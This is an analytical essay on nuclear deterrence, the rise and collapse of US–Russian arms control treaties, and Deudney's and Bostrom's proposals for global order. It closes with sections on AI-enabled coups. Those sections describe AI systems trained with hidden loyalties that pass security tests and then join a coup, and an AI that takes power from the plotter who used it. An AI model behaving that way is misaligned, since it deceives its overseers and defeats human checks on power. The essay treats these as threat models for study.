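Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case that fear of retaliation keeps the peace without any institutions. In a conventional war, a government can hope to win with bearable losses, and it is often mistaken. An attacker facing a nuclear power would have to destroy all its weapons at once, because a handful of surviving weapons could wreck the attacker's cities, and no general can promise such complete success. The defender therefore needs only a modest force, hidden well enough for part of it to survive, even if the other side has ten times as many weapons. Waltz concluded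 that arms races between such states were pointless and that deterrence needed little help from treaties. He also thought that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might do more good than harm.

Events since 1945 give this some support. The superpowers armed each other's enemies for forty years but avoided open war with each other. When India and Pakistan fought around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir. But fear of retaliation had not stopped Pakistan from starting the fighting, which killed about a thousand soldiers.

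Waltz's argument is about leaders deciding whether to attack, but fear of retaliation does not prevent false alarms. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training program into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A government that believes such a warning has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to launch its missiles before it loses them, and fear of losing them is a reason to launch.

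Waltz's supporters can fairly answer that all these alarms ended peacefully, and that Petrov's superiors would have had to make the same mistake before anyone launched anything. Claims that Petrov single-handedly saved the world go too far. But the checks worked within a few minutes, at times when nobody was fighting. The same warnings would have been more believable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Deudney notes that later evidence shows the crisis came closer to nuclear use than people had realised.

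Waltz also expected frightened leaders to stop quickly if a few weapons did explode. But *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) reports that when two American research institutions ran a war game about Taiwan, 3 of the 15 runs ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The game shows that experienced players, who know what the weapons do, sometimes fail to stop, though it can't establish that the real chance is 20 per cent.

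Lewis-Jones concludes that deterrence is a gamble and asks who is entitled to take it. A state concerned with national security, meaning its own survival, may reasonably accept a small risk of destruction to stay independent. Lewis-Jones uses "existential security" to mean the survival of humanity and its civilisation, including people in countries that have no nuclear weapons and gain nothing from the gamble. By this standard even a small yearly risk is unacceptable, and the likely remedy is to abolish nuclear weapons.

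The point about who bears the risk is good, but the standard is so strict that even abolition might not meet it, because a country could hide a few bombs or rebuild them. Lewis-Jones also accepts that existential security will fail unless states come to see it as in their national interest, so a solution still depends on the governments that have not found one.

### How the treaties worked

To make deterrence less risky, the treaties limited weapons and missile defences and let each side see what the other had.

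| Treaty | Main limits for each side | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote means | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites, cut to one in 1974, with 100 interceptors | Satellites and other remote means | The US withdrew in 2002 |
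| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001 | The US withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, by the treaty's counting rules | Inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2009 |
| SORT, 2002 | 2,200 deployed long-range warheads | No system of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
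| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all | Up to 18 inspections a year and data exchange | Expired in 2026 |

SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. A second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, never took effect because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan before the US Senate voted on it. Both sides still kept roughly to its limits for several years.

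The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences because they could encourage a first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 900. A defence that could never stop 1,000 missiles might stop the remaining 100, so a shield makes it more tempting to strike first. The other side will see the shield as preparation for an attack and build more missiles to get through it. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to preserve their mutual vulnerability. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, they also banned defences at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers on land.

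The INF Treaty went further and eliminated a whole class of weapons. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 2,692 missiles eliminated, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Crews blew the missiles up, burned them or cut them in half while inspectors from the other side watched. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for five more. The inspections then stopped, which caused trouble later.

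New START, between the United States and Russia, combined most of these methods. It required the two sides to share a database of their weapons and the weapons' locations and to notify each other of changes. It also barred them from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding weapons from those satellites. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, every missile and bomber carried its own identifying number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk. Ten times a year, inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, and at a missile or submarine base they could pick a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, but the number had to be visible. Inspectors could make another eight visits a year to places that held only non-deployed weapons.

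The chance that ten inspections a year would catch cheating depends on how many missiles carry extra warheads. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles and cannot remove them in time, and inspectors check ten missiles a year, chosen at random. The inspectors have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year, and about an 88 per cent chance by the end of the second. If the country overloads only one missile in a hundred, the chance is about 10 per cent a year.

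Inspections of this kind are good at catching large violations but often miss small ones. Countries with large arsenals can tolerate this because the Joint Chiefs' one per cent would be about 16 warheads out of 1,550.

### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, the Federation of American Scientists estimates, and has a little over 12,000 now. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit the treaties with dramatic cuts in the American and Russian stockpiles, which made up nearly all of the total.

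The treaties deserve only part of the credit. The SALT agreements limited launchers, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1972 to its peak. Later treaties capped the warheads each side deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, but did not require either side to dismantle the warheads it removed. Even New START's cap of 1,550 was loose, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead although some could carry 16 or more. Deudney observes that nuclear arms control has mostly controlled the vehicles that carry the weapons.

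Many of the largest cuts happened without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without agreed ceilings or inspections. This was the fastest episode of mutual restraint, but it came as the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was falling apart, and neither side could verify the other's cuts. American officials still complain that Russia has many more short-range weapons, and successive administrations have failed to negotiate limits on them.

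More distinctively, the treaties gave each side information about the other's arsenal. By early 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Planners who know how many warheads the other side has do not need to prepare for a worst-case estimate.

### How the system came apart

The United States was the first to withdraw, leaving the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice on 13 December 2001, arguing that the treaty belonged to the Cold War and stopped America from defending itself against countries such as North Korea. Russia objected but stayed in START I. It abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect.

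The INF Treaty ended in a dispute about cheating. From at least 2013, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, and later identified a cruise missile that it said flew farther than the treaty allowed. Russia denied this. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American officers had no right to inspect the missile. The treaty's commission for settling such disputes could only bring the two sides together to talk. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

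Inspections under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. Both sides stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia said it was suspending the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russia cited Western efforts to defeat it in that war, along with British and French nuclear weapons. Russia stopped exchanging data but promised to keep to the main limits. The US State Department called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures.

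New START allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better one. American officials want it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and to address China's growing arsenal. China has refused to join, saying that the two largest nuclear powers must cut first.

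Russia's foreign minister said in February that his country would stay within the old limits as long as America did. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to that effect (Antiwar.com, *State Department Official*, 2026). By late September negotiations had still not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

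On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on this 41 years earlier. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. So by late 2026, a conditional Russian promise and a nonbinding declaration had replaced the treaties.

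Bringing China in would make a new treaty harder to design as well as to negotiate. Two countries can agree on equal numbers. But suppose America wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, in case it has to fight both, while Russia insists on equality with America. No set of numbers satisfies both demands unless China has none. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030.

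### Did arms control fail, or did governments give it up?

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, predicted much of this in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that arms control is "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Governments that might fight each other will not accept limits that could make them lose a war, he reasoned, so the only governments that accept limits are those that were not going to fight anyway. Deudney argues that the agreements had reduced the danger, and he blames the collapse on governments' failure to maintain and extend them.

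Gray's rule fits many of the dates. Moscow and Washington made their deepest cuts around 1991, when they were becoming friends, and Russia stopped sharing data when the West was arming Ukraine. But the rule fits 1972 poorly, when the two sides were dangerous enemies and still agreed to limits. Nixon signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally whose ports Soviet ships were using. New START's ceilings also seem to have roughly held through three years of the war in Ukraine, although, according to a State Department report, Russia may have slightly exceeded them for parts of 2024.

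The end of the ABM Treaty is more revealing. Relations were good in 2001, so the treaty was possible and, in Bush's opinion, unnecessary. Russia later developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which Putin says are meant to get past American missile defences. Putin has obvious reasons to blame America, and Russia might have built these weapons anyway. But when relations turned bad, the limits that might have reassured both sides were gone. Gray's slogan leaves out the possibility that a treaty that seems unnecessary while relations are good will keep the rivalry manageable when they worsen.

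Deudney is therefore right that the collapse was a choice. But a theory that relies on mutual restraint needs to explain why states failed to persist with arms control, not just say that they did. The stronger party left the ABM Treaty because it thought it could do better alone, and the treaty contained no serious penalty for leaving.

### One person's decision

None of these treaties addressed who may start a nuclear war. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike alone. An officer carrying a briefcase of attack options always stays close to the president, who confirms the order with codes from a card. Advisers can object if there is time, but neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a veto. Land-based missiles could leave their silos within about five minutes of the order.

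Launching from a missile control centre takes two officers, each with a separate key, but no such mutual restraint applies to the president. This is strange in a country whose founders would not let the president call out the militia against Pennsylvanian farmers until a judge had signed a certificate.

Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal second check on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order with him, though he had no legal power to do this.

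Deudney calls such arrangements despotic and argues that nuclear weapons have made the states that own them more monarchical, more secretive and less accountable. The scholar Sterre van Buuren argues that nuclear weapons and democracy conflict. One reason to think so is that voters cannot judge war plans they are not allowed to read. Another is that Congress's power to declare war means little if the war could be over before Congress meets.

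After a nuclear war, there may be no working court to examine the president's decision. This weakens the argument that voters know about this power when they choose a president and that democracies often delegate urgent decisions. A police officer, for example, may shoot without asking a court, but a court can examine the shooting afterwards and punish the officer.

The case for sole authority depends on speed, and it is weaker than it looks. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that no surprise attack could reliably destroy, so it could retaliate hours later, after several people had agreed. Using nuclear weapons first does not require a fast decision either. Since 2016, some members of Congress have proposed a law requiring a declaration of war before a president could use them first, but Congress has not passed it. Much of the conflict with democracy therefore comes from how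 governments run their arsenals, which they could change without disarming. Secrecy would be harder to remove, since submarines have to hide to survive.

Deudney wants several "concurrent authorities" to share the launch decision, and he wants states to amend their constitutions in parallel so that no country slows its launch decisions alone. He places this step after states have shrunk their arsenals and separated warheads from missiles.

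### Anyone could leave

The treaties were partly negarchic. They were a case of co-binding, and neither side could give the other orders. Officers from each superpower counted warheads on the other's missiles, which the Soviet government of 1946 would have found unthinkable. But each side kept its own weapons, ready to fire, under its own leader's control.

The treaties created no authority above the parties. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission was a forum where they could raise complaints. If one side thought the other had cheated, it could protest, copy the violation or leave. Either party could withdraw on three months' notice if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". When South Carolina claimed a similar right in 1832, President Jackson was ready to use force. A government that leaves an arms treaty faces only the danger that its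 rival will build more weapons too. Fear of the other side's arsenal enforced the limits, as Waltz would have expected.

Deudney's proposed nuclear union would be a confederation with an explicit right of withdrawal, as the arms control treaties had, but his design relies on making departure slow. States would dismantle all their deployed nuclear weapons and keep only the means to rebuild them, in fortified sites that the other members could watch. He notes that the world's supply of weapons material would roughly fill a school basketball gymnasium, so keeping track of it should be feasible. A state that left would still need time to rebuild its weapons, and the others would see it start and could do the same.

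The right to leave a treaty is much more dangerous when a country can build up its forces soon after leaving. After the United States gave notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, it needed more than two years to put its first interceptors in Alaska, so Russia had plenty of time to respond. New START gave less protection because both countries kept a large reserve of warheads in storage and could load some of them onto bombers within weeks and onto missiles over months or a few years. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, has warned the Senate that Russia could do this faster than the United States.

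Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, argues that the next treaty should concentrate on inspections and information rather than numerical limits. That would restore much of what was useful about New START, and it might suit three countries that cannot agree on a ratio. But it would not give anyone more time. Governments would have to store warheads away from missiles to do that, as China did with most of its arsenal for decades without a treaty. China now appears to keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime.

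## Bostrom's case for a single global authority

The nuclear treaties bound two governments, each of which knew roughly what weapons the other had and where they were. Such a treaty does nothing to stop a small group with its own weapon. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how the world would cope if a dozen people could get a weapon as destructive as a hydrogen bomb. He concluded that some technologies would require both intensive policing inside every country and a global authority able to make every country carry it out.

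### What if the bomb had been easy to make?

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, students would have wondered what it was hiding, and some of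 them would have worked it out. Confiscating all the glass and metal in the world would have been hopeless.

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

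1. **Limited policing.** No state can watch its people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
2. **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, least of all when their own security is at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

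Deudney uses "anarchy" only for the lack of an authority above the actors. Bostrom's "semi-anarchy" also includes states' limited control over individuals. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and Bostrom worries about what would happen if a murderer could kill a million people.

He sorts the possible black balls into four types.

| Type | Example | Why it ends in disaster | Main remedy |
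|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter" | Well-meaning people miscalculate | More caution, though this helps only if everyone else is cautious too |
| 1 | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Some of the many people who can do it will want to | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | A few powerful states have good reason to attack | Global governance |
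| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Very many people gain a little from doing slight damage | Global governance |

Weapons scientists have made serious mistakes of the sort in the first row, fanciful as it sounds. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, they predicted an explosion of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and they were right.

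AI could fit more than one row. Bostrom lists it among the technologies that might make a first strike attractive. He also describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch an AI system before it is safe or lose the lead to a more reckless rival.

### Why policing alone would not do

Bostrom considers two other solutions and expects little from either. Stopping technological development would mean halting invention nearly everywhere, which he regards as a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of research, but that would only delay the danger.

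The other way is to change people's motives. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 100,000, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the supply of attackers helps only if the number required lies between the new supply and the old one. That gap spans about 0.3 powers of ten out of five, or 6 per cent of the possibilities.

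This leaves policing and global governance. Policing does not help against a safe first strike, because the state itself is the attacker. Bostrom also notes that tighter control at home has often made states more formidable in war. Global governance alone would not stop a lone bomb-maker.

Some technologies require both. Suppose five moderately skilled people could in a year make a germ that kills billions after a single release. Every state would have to watch its own laboratories and citizens very closely. But some state might refuse, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, and one refusal would expose everybody. Bostrom compares such a state, even if admirable in other ways, to a failed state that harbours pirates. Other states would need a way to make it comply.

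He also argues that it would be too late to start building a surveillance system once the danger was obvious. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to kill people with it the next. The system would take years to build, so governments might have to build it in advance and keep it on standby.

Bostrom presents this argument as one reason for stronger policing and global governance. He says he is leaving aside most of the reasons against them, and he does not judge which side is stronger. He also says that, for this argument, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Craig feared that Deudney's order would in practice amount to this kind of dominance.

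### Does a singleton need a ruler?

Bostrom had already named the kind of order that could solve such problems. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controls the major features of its territory, including taxes and borders.

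For Bostrom, a singleton could be a world dictator, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It can contain many kinds of people pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does. He groups these arrangements together because they can all solve global coordination problems.

So a singleton need not be a hierarchy. The present United States shows on a smaller scale how a federation could be one. It taxes everyone and can put down a secession, yet no one person or office has the final say on everything. The union of 1832 is more doubtful, since South Carolina could still bargain over whether to obey. Deudney's nuclear union would not be a singleton, because its members keep the right to leave.

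Bostrom's definition allows "supremacy" to belong either to a constitution or to the people in charge. If it belongs to a constitution, voters can throw out the whole government without threatening the singleton. If it belongs to the people in charge, an opposition party is an internal threat, which the singleton is by definition able to crush. Allowing both is reasonable for a concept meant to cover every possible future, but Deudney would see constitutional supremacy as a solution to the problem that supreme rulers pose.

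Bostrom recognised the dangers of the second kind. People would have nowhere to flee and no neighbour to rescue them, and the regime would have no rivals to overtake it or give its reformers an example to copy. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might last forever. He still thought that humanity would more likely than not form a singleton of some kind eventually.

### Who restrains the authority?

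Deudney's theory is mainly about weapons and states, so this reference is making an inference when it applies the theory to AI. He and Bostrom offer a similar basic diagnosis, that people can survive anarchy at one level of technology but not at another. Bostrom's safe first strike is a clear case of Deudney's first anarchy.

Bostrom and Deudney disagree about the remedy. Bostrom says that with effective global governance the solution to the first-strike problem "becomes trivial", because the authority can forbid the weapons and inspect everyone. It might keep some nuclear weapons in case anybody cheats. For Deudney, the hard part is then restraining the authority itself. In *Bounding Power*, he traces insecurity to "the absence of restraint on violent power", whoever has the power, and an authority with the world's only nuclear weapons would have a great deal of it.

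Bostrom discusses one restraint, which he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. This is similar to Deudney's proposal that several authorities share the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Bostrom and Deudney could probably agree on many designs.

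They would still disagree about how many people should be able to say no. Suppose, for illustration, that five independent parties each have a 95 per cent chance of approving a justified request in time and a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive one. The designer has to decide how many of them must approve a request.

| Approvals required | Acts when it should | Acts when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
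| One party, acting alone | 95% | 10% |
| All five | 77% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring everyone's consent makes abuse very unlikely, but the system fails almost a quarter of the time when it is needed. Requiring consent from three out of five makes both abuse and failure less likely than they are with a single decision-maker, so mutual restraint need not make a system less reliable. This holds only if the five are independent, because people who all belong to the same party or fear the same general amount to one decision-maker.

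### Restraint that doesn't reach small groups

The strongest argument for one authority is that restraint among states does not cover anyone who isn't a state. Deudney recognises this danger in his account of the revolution school. He reports that the school's case has grown stronger partly because nuclear weapons could leak to cults, criminal gangs, revolutionaries or people plotting a coup.

Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) credits Deudney with the word "omniviolence" for what happens when such groups can kill on a huge scale. The article measures this by the ratio of killers to killed. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people load about ten million tiny drones into three lorries. Each drone carries an explosive charge of a gram or two and software for picking out its victims. If one in ten found a target, the three people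 would kill a million. The example shows the direction of change better than the present danger, because the attackers would have to buy ten million armed drones undetected.

The problem gets much worse as the number of actors grows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none does is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe within the year is about 63 per cent. For nine nuclear states with the same individual risk, the chance would be only about 0.9 per cent.

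If the police stop 99 out of every 100 attempts, the yearly risk drops to about 1 per cent, but over 50 years that adds up to 39 per cent. Nuclear powers can accept the Joint Chiefs' one per cent because they keep weapons to deter a cheat. Such weapons cannot deter people who are willing to die, and one germ that the police miss may be enough.

It is unclear whether 1,000 such groups exist, and history so far suggests that mass killing is harder than it looks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but when it tried to spread anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground two years later killed 14 people, and purer gas might have killed far more. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that mass destruction is becoming easy and warns against relying too heavily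 on governance to prevent it.

Aum's failures are less reassuring now than they were in 2018. The cult had the wrong strain, which a competent adviser would have pointed out. It lacked expertise more than money or malice, and expertise is what an AI system can most easily supply.

### Police at home, inspectors from abroad

A defender of Deudney could reply that restraint among states can extend to small groups if the states agree to police them. Each state would control dangerous materials and equipment on its own territory and the others would inspect its controls, so no world police force would be necessary. This reply is this reference's own inference.

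Bostrom's scheme also leaves daily policing to states, so the disagreement is only about whether somebody must be able to force an unwilling state to do its share.

Governments already use a version of the republican method against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which has about 40 members, sends experts from some countries to evaluate the laws and police work of others. It publishes the results and blacklists the worst performers, whose banks then find it hard to do business abroad. This has persuaded countries all over the world to pass similar laws, though no sovereign commands them to.

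But it hasn't stopped much money laundering. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Countries passed the laws because other countries were checking, but catching people proved much harder. A method that stops so little would be no use against a germ that can kill billions.

The method works better where a weapon depends on something scarce. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make all synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody needs a synthesis machine at home and inspectors can leave most people alone. The consultants of 1946 had the same idea about uranium. The method fails when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries, or when the dangerous item is a computer file that anyone can copy.

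In those cases governments would have to watch people. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He notes that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output. Covering everyone alive today would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, less than half of world military spending, so the world may be able to afford it.

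The mistakes would be harder to accept. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every member of the residual. Bostrom guesses that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

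Mutual inspection would also give foreigners access to sensitive information, because they would have to check that each country's surveillance was working. An inspector who can test whether China's system catches plotters can also learn a good deal about Chinese citizens, officials and soldiers, and the Chinese government would expect him to report it home. Inspectors would learn less if they tested the system with staged plots instead of reading its files, but they would still need to know that the government hadn't exempted its friends from surveillance.

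Deudney uses the phrase "liberty fallout" for the rights that people lose when states fight terrorism. This loss matters to his theory because a government that watches everyone gains great power over its people, and an agreement between states doesn't by itself restrain how each one uses that power at home. The reply therefore preserves the idea of a world without a single ruler, but it may leave people under many national governments with unchecked power.

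The right to leave is another weakness. If a country withdraws from a missile treaty, the others can respond by building missiles too, but if it stops monitoring its laboratories, they gain nothing by doing the same. They would have to isolate it or force it to comply, so a negarchic union needs stricter exit rules for this kind of danger than Deudney proposes for nuclear weapons.

### Rulers who need nobody's help

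The strongest argument against a single authority concerns subordinates' ability to refuse orders, which keeps rulers in check when the law does not. A dictator cannot arrest a million people without the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and clerks.

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. Bostrom mentions that at one point they held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear strike. The briefcases didn't help them take the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin and a large crowd were defying them. An elite KGB unit refused to storm it, army commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed after three days.

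Refusing to carry out orders often fails to stop a ruler. In Beijing in 1989, one general declined to lead his troops against the protesters, so the government used other troops and jailed him. Stalin always had enough people willing to carry out executions. Still, a ruler who depends on many people has to keep enough of them loyal, and that limits what he can do.

Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, has argued that nuclear weapons already removed part of this check. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear Weapons Are Incompatible With the U.S. Constitution and Democracy*, she calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let very few people kill very many without the population having to take part. A president still needs people at home to arrest judges and collect taxes, which nuclear weapons can't do, but AI could do both.

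Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They describe three ways a small group could take power, even in an established democracy, by using AI that is more capable than people at most things. Davidson also discusses the danger at length in an interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025).

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He no longer needs human supporters.
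- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains its systems to serve him while appearing normal. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup once the army has deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government are the only ones who can use the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and they build up power until they can seize the rest.

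Replacing soldiers with AI could weaken a safeguard against coups even if an AI system refused illegal orders as often as a soldier would. Suppose that a coup needs 20 army units, that each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and that one refusal would stop it. If the units decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. This is the same formula that showed the danger from 1,000 small groups, but here one unit's refusal prevents harm. If copies of one AI model control all 20 units, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance of a refusal falls to about 10 per cent.

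Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies write and enforce rules against helping with coups, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the example, if the 20 units ran on models from four companies, there would be four decisions instead of one, and the chance of at least one refusal would rise from 10 to 34 per cent. These proposals are federal-republican practices in Deudney's sense, because they divide control over the means of force.

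Part of the proposal has since appeared in an AI company's published rules. In January 2026 Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models, which tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The company wrote that power grabs have historically needed many people's cooperation, and that it wants the models' refusal to act as a similar check. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some models it trains for specialised uses, and a military customer might well want one of those.

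The larger weakness of such rules is that whoever trains a model can retrain it. A general who distrusts his officers can replace them, but that takes time and people notice. A few engineers might retrain a model in a few days. A rule against coups is therefore only as strong as the outside checks on the people who can change it.

A plotter who uses AI to take over a country might also lose control of the AI. One comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that he has to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and has few human supporters left to stop it from taking power for itself. This risk should alarm careful plotters, but may not deter reckless ones.

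### One capital or many

Bostrom touches on the same danger in a footnote. He imagines rulers willing to kill much of their own population, with an AI police force to put down resistance and robots to replace the workers. He is somewhat reassured that such rulers would have less reason for mass murder, since the police would keep them in power anyway and the robots would make enough for everyone. That may be right, but it doesn't reduce the danger of despotism, because the people would depend on the goodwill of rulers who no longer needed them.

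This is close to a fatal objection to a world authority unless the safeguards are extremely good. The authority's AI police would be the most powerful force on earth, and a group that captured them would not have to fear foreign enemies or a disobedient army.

Each member of a negarchic union faces the same threat of a coup. Treaties limit what governments do to one another, but a coup takes place inside one of them. In a union of 20 states with AI-run armies, plotters would have 20 governments to target, so successful coups might well be more common than under a single authority. Each would be less final, since people could flee and the other members could help the resistance.

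A member state captured by one ruler would also be harder to inspect. Inspectors depend partly on leaks from engineers, questions from legislators and reports in newspapers. A ruler with machines that obey him needs none of these people, so he could prepare to break the union's rules with very few people knowing. The American Constitution guarantees every state a republican form of government. A union of states with advanced AI would have a stronger reason to do the same, because each member's safety would depend on who controlled the machines in the others.

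This protection works only if no member is far ahead. If the state with the best AI falls to a coup, or decides it no longer needs the union, the rest may not be strong enough to resist, and the world could end up under a single authority that nobody agreed to. A rival that expected this would have reason to act before the leader's systems were ready, and sabotage would be one of the few means available short of war.

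## Deterring a race to superintelligence by threat of sabotage

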